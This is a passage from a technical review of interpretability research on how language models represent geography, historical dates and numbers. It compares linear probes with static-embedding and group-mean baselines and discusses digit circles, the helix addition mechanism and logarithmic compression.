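| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
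| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², the article vectors predict coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and their result for year of death is within sampling error of Llama-2-7B's. But the language models have clearly lower median errors on places. Pythia's median error is 1,192 km, less than half that of the article vectors. R² is based on squared error, which depends heavily on the worst misses, so Pythia must make enough large errors to offset its smaller typical error.

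The article vectors also have an advantage over the language models because each is already matched to the right place or person, which a language model must identify from the name. They were also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can carry this much information, rather than as a fair competitor. He reports similar results for static embeddings on probes of pain and emotion.

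### Sorting into countries and centuries

A probe can get a high R² just by sorting places into countries. Suppose a test set has three Norwegian towns at latitudes 60, 64 and 68 and three Kenyan towns at −2, 0 and 2. A probe predicts 68, 64 and 60 for the Norwegian towns and 2, 0 and −2 for the Kenyan ones. It reverses the order within each country, but its R² is 0.97 because nearly all the variance in latitude is between Norway and Kenya.

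The real data have the same problem. Barenholtz tested a predictor that takes each place's true country and outputs the average position of that country's training places. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any of the language models. For historical figures, a predictor given only the century had an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

To measure order within groups, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from the predictions and from the true values, then correlated the remainders. Predictions based only on the country would score 0 on this test. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. For dates within centuries, Llama-2-7B scored 0.12, and no method scored above 0.14. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's latitude predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from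 0.88 to 0.93. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage in R² comes mostly from coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide.

But a probe that reads a true map or timeline with some error would also do poorly within small groups. If the errors are random and equally large everywhere, the expected correlation within groups is roughly

r = √(s / (s + 1 − R²))

where s is the share of the variance that lies within groups. For year of death, s is 0.004 and Llama-2-7B's R² is 0.78, which gives an expected correlation of 0.13. The observed value is 0.12, so the weak order within centuries isn't evidence against a timeline. For places, the same formula gives 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude. The observed values of 0.35 and 0.23 are clearly lower, so this probe does rely on country more than it would if it were reading an evenly blurred map.

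Results on newer models also fit a blurred timeline. In *Concept Incongruence* (2025), Bai, Peng and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether a historical figure was alive in a given year. The probes did worse the closer that year was to the year of death. Models' answers about places are also more accurate at a coarse scale. Given coordinates in *GPSBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 named the right country 81% of the time and the right city 13%. A blurred map and a list of which places are in which country would both produce that pattern, so it can't separate the two explanations.

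### Is there finer information that the probe misses?

The world probe may also understate what the activations contain. It minimises total error, and since about 96% of the variance lies between countries, its weights mostly tell countries apart. Barenholtz tested this by removing from the activations everything a linear map could predict from a place's true country. He then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to almost 0, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

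This is some of the best evidence for a map in Barenholtz's data, because country membership can't account for it. Word associations account for only part of it. When he also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict beyond country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing the same amount of variation at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 after he removed the century, and 0.03 after he also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict.

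Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for US places also shows that the activations contain more than country membership, because it reached an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B on places that are all in one country. But the activations might encode only which state each place is in. Barenholtz didn't run static embeddings or a state-mean predictor on the US places, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.80 either would explain.

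### Leaving out continents and periods

A random split tests a probe on new places from familiar countries. Barenholtz instead held out one continent at a time, and every method then did worse than always guessing the mean of the held-out places. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. With the Americas held out, Llama-2-7B's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees with a random split.

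This shows that the probe can't be trusted outside the region it was trained on, but it doesn't rule out a map. The model may use coordinates other than latitude and longitude, so the probe would have to learn the conversion from examples. If the activations form a curved surface, a conversion that works for Europe, Africa and Asia can fail for the Americas. Gurnee and Tegmark's test was easier because leaving out a single country usually keeps its neighbours in the training data.

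For historical figures, Barenholtz divided the death years into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. Over all five, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, 0.11 for Pythia and below 0 for the static vectors. Errors were largest in the earliest and latest periods, where the probe had to predict beyond its training range. Llama-2-7B's median errors there were 509 and 337 years. In the three middle periods they were 133, 108 and 97 years, close to the 101 years of a random split. GloVe's errors in the middle periods were 174, 156 and 183 years, also close to its 174 years under a random split. A probe can therefore also predict a missing period between two known ones from word associations, though less accurately.

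### Controls for a regression probe

Each of these tests addresses a different way in which a probe can score well without reading a map or timeline.

| Control | Procedure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | Train the same probe on static embeddings of the same inputs | Fixed word associations already give a similar score |
| Group-mean baseline | Predict each item from the average of its true group | Group membership alone would give a similar score |
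| Within-group correlation | Subtract group means from predictions and true values, then correlate them | The probe doesn't order items inside a group |
| Held-out range | Leave a whole region or interval out of the training data | The probe fails outside familiar values |
| Shuffled labels | Retrain the probe on randomly reassigned values | The probe can succeed by memorising |

The last control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could learn only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task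 and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slightly better score on the real task might therefore reflect its greater ability to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such labels don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label. The ideal probe for the control only memorises each word's label, so the control may not be a fair comparison for a task that depends on context.

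Places need a different version of this control. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in the training and test texts. If each place name appears only once, a probe trained on shuffled coordinates learns nothing that applies to the test places, and its R² will be about 0 or lower whatever the activations contain. A more useful control would shuffle latitudes only among places in the same country. The probe could still learn each country's average latitude but nothing about positions within it. The difference in R² between the real probe and this control would measure how much positions within countries add.

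*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Its control shuffles the labels within each position, so every position keeps its success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC gain of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

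For a projection onto a difference of means, the equivalent control is to choose the high and low examples at random. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) do this for the dates of news articles. They also choose articles at random but keep them in date order, to check whether the direction depends on articles from the very beginning and end of the period.

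### A map or a set of associations?

Probe accuracy alone doesn't show that Llama-2 has a map, since static vectors reach most of the same R². Better evidence is that Llama-2-7B's typical error is much smaller, and that some order remains within countries after Barenholtz removes country membership and static associations. Both results show that Llama-2-7B holds more precise information than these static vectors do. But as Barenholtz points out, that information could still be a finer set of associations rather than a map. His largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and larger models might order places better within countries or generalise better to held-out continents.

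The two explanations also overlap. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent each place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, from large regions down to neighbourhoods. A few country features would give only a crude map, but features for many overlapping regions of different sizes could locate a place quite precisely. Sorting by country would then be the coarsest level of the map.

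A language model trained only on text must also build any map from patterns in that text. Finding the same information in static embeddings therefore shows where a map could come from, but it doesn't show that the language model lacks one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) argues that whether a model has a map depends on what it uses. Word statistics partly mirror geography, so activations that match the statistics will also partly match the world, even if the model relies only on the statistics.

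Williams proposes two separate interventions, one that brings the activations closer to the real layout of places and one that brings them closer to the pattern of word associations. If the model relies on a map, the first should improve its answers more. Chen and colleagues tried only the first intervention.

The best test cases are places far from the countries they are associated with. French Guiana, for example, shares a language and institutions with France but lies in South America. A probe that relies on those associations instead of a map should place it too close to Europe.

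## Are numbers encoded on a line, a logarithmic scale or as digits?

Numbers are a stricter test of how a network encodes quantities than latitude is, because a model needs exact information about 37 and 25 to add them but can answer most questions about a city without knowing its latitude. Researchers have proposed that language models encode a number as a position on a line, as a logarithm, as separate decimal digits, or as positions on several circles at once.

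### A line for the logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained ridge probes on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The models read 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. The probes predicted each number from the activation at its last digit. R² was high at every layer, and small neural networks did no better than the linear probes.

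However, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, so "linearly" in the paper's title means that a weighted sum of coordinates follows the logarithm, not the number itself. This result supports a logarithmic scale at least as well as an evenly spaced one.

R² is also a weak measure on this dataset. If the numbers of each length are drawn evenly, the number of digits alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 its predictions followed the individual values closely. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as those in the problem. These did consistently worse, so the activations encode more than the number's length. But at every layer, fewer than half of the original probes' predictions were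 within 1% of the true number.

To test whether Mistral-7B uses this information, Zhu and colleagues added the probe's direction to its activations at layers 14 to 19. The model then gave a larger answer in 73% of cases, such as 12515 instead of 6455 for 2936 + 3519. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test doesn't show that the model reads a precise amount from this direction.

A second experiment suggests that the model adds digit by digit. Mistral reads each digit as a separate token, and a probe can read the number so far at each one, such as 567 at the third digit of 5678. Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation at the third digit with one from a run in which the number was 9999. If the model used the number so far, this should have changed 5678 to 9998. Instead, the answer to 5678 + 1234 rose from 6912 to 6932, as if the number had become 5698.

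### Compression without labels

A probe trained on true values can distort the spacing between numbers to match those values. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, avoided this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most without using labels. They took numbers around powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020, and had models copy them in prompts of the form "5=5, 98=98, 1003=". They projected the activation at the final equals sign onto the first PCA direction and averaged the results for each power of ten.

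They then estimated β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring averages grows at each step. If position is linear in the number, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, and β is 10. If position is linear in the logarithm, all gaps are equal and β is 1. The table compares PCA with partial least squares, a linear method that, unlike PCA, uses the true values. Each result comes from the layer where the method fitted best.

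| Model | Rank correlation, PCA | Share of variation captured, PCA | β, PCA | β, trained on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 60% | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 31% | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 32% | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 44% | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 48% | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 35% | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, β is much closer to 1 than to 10 in every model, although the value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its numbers are barely in order. Training a regression probe on the true values raises β in all six models, so the spacing measured this way is partly created by the probe.

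Text length could explain some of the compression, because a number's digit count grows roughly with its logarithm. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia, the letter strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. In Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation for letter strings was only 0.45, so length explains less there.

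The order was also weaker for facts about the world. When the models had to recall people's birth years, a projection trained on the true years had a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva used their circular probes on the numbers from 1 to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, holding out 200 numbers for testing. The probes read every base-10 digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. For most other bases, accuracy was no higher than 20%. Llama separates the digits even though it has a single token for every number up to 999. Mistral has one token per digit, which might explain its result.

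A probe that placed all 2,000 values around one circle was right less than 1% of the time. This doesn't rule out an approximate code for the whole value, because neighbouring values on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. Neighbouring digits on a circle of ten are 36 degrees apart, so an error of one degree would make the whole value wrong but leave every digit correct.

The models' mistakes are better evidence for a digit code. When Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas noise in a single overall value would mostly produce near misses. When Llama compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, its accuracy was 94% if they differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds, so a difference of hundreds was no easier to detect than a difference of a few units.

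Levy and Geva then changed single digits inside Llama. While the model completed sums such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe at layer 3. This should move the digit halfway round its circle, turning 375 into 325 if the digit is the 7. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. An equivalent change along a linear value direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but given the many failures, the model may also encode numbers in other ways, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

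### A helix of one line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with circles. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They describe the activation for a number *a* as

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

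The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, gives each of these nine functions its own direction in activation space. A line and one circle would make an ordinary helix, like a spring, but this fit combines the line with four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the three shortest periods because a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period, had peaks there. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

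The table places 37 and 47 on the helix, with 38 for comparison. Each pair gives a cosine and a sine.

| Part of the helix | 37 | 47 | 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 37 | 47 | 38 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.73, 0.68) |

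The numbers 37 and 47 agree on six of the nine coordinates because both end in 7. They differ only on the line and the largest circle. The number 38 is closer to 37 than 47 is on both of these, but it has a different position from 37 on each of the three small circles.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For example, to add 37 and 25 on the circle of period 10, we add 252 degrees and 180 degrees. The total is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of the digit 2. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, and their total of 223.2 is the position of 62. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same position on each circle but different positions on the line.

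Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. They traced it through GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

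Their main evidence comes from activation patching, or copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model a sum such as 37 + 25, then the same sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced that number's activation with the helix's reconstruction of the activation for 37. The table shows how much this raised the model's score for the original answer, using the best layer for each method. The baselines are the real activation for 37 and reconstructions from nine PCA directions or a nine-term polynomial.

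| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Nine PCA directions | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, and nearly all of this came from the circles. Removing the helix's directions also damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula doesn't simply fit any data. But for division and multiplication, nine general-purpose directions did better than the helix. For division, a smooth polynomial did as well as the helix, which suggests that GPT-J relies less on the circles there.

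A line alone isn't precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to give the wrong whole number.

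GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. An error of 10 in either direction keeps the correct position on all three small circles.

The evidence is strongest for GPT-J and for numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the first PCA direction jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers may be encoded differently. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months.

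### Sine waves shared across models

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. The Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models have one vector for each number from 0 to 999. Because each number has only one vector, a probe that identifies numbers from their vectors has to be tested on numbers it never saw in training.

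The probe by Kadlčík and colleagues represents every whole number as a fixed list of sines and cosines. It learns one linear map for the model's vectors and another for these lists, then picks the number whose list best matches the vector after both are mapped. This works even for numbers the probe wasn't trained on, because they have lists too. The probe was almost always right in most models, and it did better than probes based on the number's value, logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy fell to 0 when the researchers shuffled the vectors.

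The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose vectors showed little of the wave pattern. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well without this pattern in its input vectors.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these four numbers to fit the pattern, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This suggests that the pattern helps the model add, though the test covered only four numbers.

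Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models they compared. They also studied numbers in ordinary text about times, medicine, cooking and arithmetic, not just isolated numbers. An improved wave probe read these numbers with over 90% accuracy at most layers, and the drops below 80% were mostly at the first and last layers. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary text.

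When the models got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The method requires knowing the answer beforehand, so it is useful mainly as evidence that later layers can use the pattern.

A strong wave pattern doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, even in simple counts of how often each number appears in text. The study trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of language network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a linear probe did no better than chance at reading the last digit of its numbers. The same kind of probe scored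 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The peak shows that numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4 have different average positions, but a probe can't tell the two groups apart if they overlap too much, as they did in the LSTM.

### Weber's law and the spacing of numbers

Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed fraction of the size of the stimulus. If the fraction is 20%, people can barely tell 10 from 12 or 100 from 120. A logarithmic scale has this property because it gives equal ratios equal distances. People also compare written numbers faster when the ratio between them is larger, according to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026).

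Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to reconcile the earlier findings by measuring distances between activations. He gave the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences, and averaged the activations for each number. He then tested whether the distance between the averages for each of the 325 pairs of numbers followed the difference between the numbers or between their logarithms. He did the same for durations and for lengths such as 1 metre.

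The logarithm fitted better than the plain difference in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers. At Llama's best layers for numbers, it explained 83–88% of the variance in distance, against 14–32% for the plain difference. To check for effects of text length, Cacioli separated the contributions of the logarithm and the number of digits. The logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variance and the number of digits for 8–15%.

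These results show that the overall spacing is compressed, but they give little evidence for or against digit circles. The digit count doesn't test whether a model encodes the 3 and the 7 in 37, because 82 has the same count. Every tested value above 9 except 15 ends in 0, so the units digit barely varies. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if the three smooth curves he tried fitted badly. They fitted well, so he didn't run the search. He notes that his method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compression.

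Cacioli's explanation is efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to the values that occur most often. If each number *n* appears in text with a frequency proportional to 1/n, the numbers from 10 to 100 appear as often in total as those from 100 to 1,000. Giving both ranges equal precision produces a logarithmic scale. In about six million whole numbers from web pages, Cacioli found that frequency fell as n to the power −0.77, which is close enough to −1 for the theory to predict roughly logarithmic spacing. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a proper test would require training models on text with a different mix of numbers.

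Models with the compressed spacing couldn't always compare amounts. Llama chose the larger of two quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", 78.5% of the time, and did better when their ratio was larger. Both models were at chance on durations and lengths. Those questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the amounts.

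Cacioli also trained a ridge probe to predict the logarithm and shifted activations along the probe's direction while the models compared quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 0.028 on average, four times as much as shifts along random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. (The paper reports the layer 23 effect as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another.) In Mistral, the effect fell from 0.011 in the early layers to 0.001 in the late layers, but it was still more than twice that of random directions. Later layers may still use magnitude encoded along other directions.

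### Too few values for the dimensions

The probe used in this experiment had an R² of 1 at every layer because it had 4,096 weights and only 26 values to fit. A linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always match its training data exactly unless the penalty on the weights is strong, so this R² doesn't show that the activations encode the values perfectly.

Suppose two numbers have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 5), and their true values are 5 and 9. The weights (5, 9, 0) predict both values exactly. If we swap the values, the weights (9, 5, 0) predict the wrong values just as exactly. R² would be 1 either way, so it can't show whether the activations encode the true values, or which layer encodes them best.

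The direction isn't unique either, because the weights (3, 4, 1) also give 5 and 9. Intervening along (5, 9, 0) could have a different effect from intervening along (3, 4, 1). Cacioli acknowledges this problem and checked that the first PCA direction followed the logarithm, with a correlation above 0.80. Predicting numbers left out of training, as Kadlčík and colleagues did, is a stronger check. The problem doesn't affect the distance measurements, because they don't depend on the probe.

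### Comparing numbers inside the model and in its answers

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions that mix notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. In Mistral-7B, the probes had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3% of the true value. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

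The probes also transferred badly between notations. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A single probe trained on both did well on both, so the activations contain a direction that works for either notation, but training on one notation doesn't find it.

When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted logarithms identified the larger one no better than guessing. A logistic probe trained directly on comparisons identified the larger number with 93.5–98.9% accuracy over all pairs, and in most models it was more accurate on close pairs than comparing the logarithms. This suggests that the models compute the comparison itself, more precisely than the magnitude direction allows.

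Yet the same models answered only 50–70% of the questions correctly, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number. The probes had trained on many labelled comparisons, while the models had seen only one example in the prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on the task, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. Much of the gap between the probes and the models therefore arose because the models had not been trained to turn the comparison into an answer. Adding the probe's loss to the fine-tuning raised the average to 95%, although Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse.

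### Which accounts conflict?

The linear and logarithmic accounts don't conflict in the way the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted only logarithms, although Cacioli presents the group as having found that raw values fit better than logarithms.

The digit circles and the helix are also largely the same code. The units digit repeats every ten numbers, so its circle is the helix's circle of period 10. The tens digit would jump by 36 degrees at each new ten, while the helix's circle of period 100 turns by 3.6 degrees with every number. But a circular probe could read the tens digit from either one. If it rotates the smooth circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of its correct tens digit, and the probe picks the right digit whenever the error is under 18 degrees. Levy and Geva's high accuracy on tens digits is therefore consistent with either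 circle. One could distinguish them by checking whether 39 lies nearer to 40 than to 30, as it would on the smooth circle.

The magnitude and periodic codes can work together. Suppose a magnitude direction indicates about 740, give or take 15, and the circles show that the number ends in 43. Only 743 fits both. If the circles show only the final 3, then 733 and 753 are also possible, and mistakes will tend to be off by 10, which is the pattern in GPT-J's errors. PCA and distance measurements mainly detect the magnitude code because it accounts for most of the variation between numbers of very different sizes. Exact addition, however, depends mostly on the circles.

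The accounts disagree about the shape of the magnitude part. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has a straight line for the numbers from 0 to 99, while Cacioli's distances suggest compression over the same range. Compressed distances alone don't settle this, because distances on a helix also grow more slowly than the numbers do, since two points on a circle can't be further apart than its diameter. A better test would compare the distance between 10 and 20 with that between 80 and 90. The two are equal on a regular helix, but on a logarithmic scale the first is almost six times the second. Cacioli's 26 numbers include all four, but he didn't compare the helix with the logarithm.

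## Why can a straight-line probe read a curved code?

A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction. If the activations keep moving in that direction as a quantity grows, the probe can predict the quantity well even though the code is curved.

### Two arcs

Suppose a quantity runs evenly from −3 to 3 and a network places its values along an arc of a circle, with 0 in the middle. Each unit takes up 30 degrees if the arc is a half circle and 45 degrees if it is three quarters of a circle. In both cases the best linear probe multiplies the sine of the angle by a constant. The table shows its predictions for the upper half of the range; the lower half mirrors them.

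| True value | Prediction, half circle | Prediction, three quarters of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

On the half circle, R² is 0.986 and the predictions are all in the right order, although the predicted step from 2 to 3 is only a third of its true size. On the longer arc, R² is still 0.90, but the probe makes the same prediction for 3, the highest value, as for 1. The arc turns back beyond 2 and −2, so for a third of all values the prediction falls as the value rises.

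A high R² therefore doesn't show that a code is straight, and it doesn't guarantee a correct order. A straight line with a little noise could also give an R² of 0.986, but plotting the predictions against the true values distinguishes it from an arc. Noise scatters the predictions at random, while an arc puts them too far from 0 in the middle of each half of the range and too close to 0 at the ends.

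In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a straight-line probe to predict how many characters Claude 3.5 Haiku had read on a line of text. The probe's predictions had an R² of 0.985, although the counts lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

### How word statistics produce waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such curves to how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns static word embeddings, and it starts from a measure of co-occurrence:

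M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂))

Here P₁₂ is the probability of finding two words close together, and P₁P₂ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. M is 0 when two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they co-occur three times as often.

Words for nearby times or places tend to co-occur more than words for distant ones. Karkada and colleagues make the stronger assumption that M depends only on the distance between two values, so that March and May have the same M as August and October. They call this translation symmetry. In English Wikipedia, the symmetry holds approximately for months and years, and M falls roughly exponentially with distance.

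Training a word embedding on these statistics gives vectors whose dot products approximate M. Suppose M is 2 for a season paired with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Centring the vectors, as PCA does, subtracts 1 from each entry and leaves 1, 0 and −1. Four points spaced evenly around a circle have exactly these dot products:

| Season | First component | Second component |
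|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 |

Reading down the columns, the first component follows a cosine wave through the year and the second follows a sine wave. With twelve months and an exponential fall-off, one pair of waves can't reproduce every entry of M, so the vectors also contain pairs that complete two cycles a year, three cycles, and so on. If *x* is a position on a range from −1 to 1 that wraps around, the components are

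a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …

For many evenly spaced values, the amplitudes are aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), up to a common factor, where σ is the distance over which co-occurrence fades, so slower waves have larger amplitudes. With σ = 1, the second pair has about 27% of the variance of the first, and the third pair has about 12%. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a plain circle, and adding a third component reveals ripples.

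### How the probe adds up the waves

None of these components equals the quantity itself. But a weighted sum of sine waves, called a Fourier series, can approximate a straight line:

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A linear probe can compute this sum up to the fastest wave in the vectors. One sine wave gives an R² of 0.61, two give 0.76, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. A probe would also score 0.61 on a full circle, the next case after the two arcs. R² rises slowly because the coordinate jumps where the range wraps around, as the month number does from 12 to 1, and a few smooth waves reproduce a jump badly.

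Years and other open ranges have no such jump, so they are easier to read. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves for these ranges have slightly different frequencies. On a range from −1 to 1, the largest component is sin(kx), where k = π − arctan(σk). Since k is always larger than π/2, the wave peaks and turns back before the end of the range. With σ = 2, the component covers about 210 degrees of a circle. A probe on this component alone would have an R² of 0.97 but would reverse the order of the outermost 7% of values at each end. Adding the next sine wave would raise R² to 0.995 and shrink the reversed part to about 4% at each end.

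Statisticians knew this pattern long before it was found in language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) derived the same wave for evenly spaced items whose similarity decays exponentially. In its map of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, based on their votes in 2005, each party formed a horseshoe, and the members at the political extremes sat slightly in from the tips.

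Karkada and colleagues also prove a limit on the probe's error. For many values on a range that wraps around, the best linear probe on the first *r* components satisfies

1 − R² ≤ 12 / (π²(r − 1))

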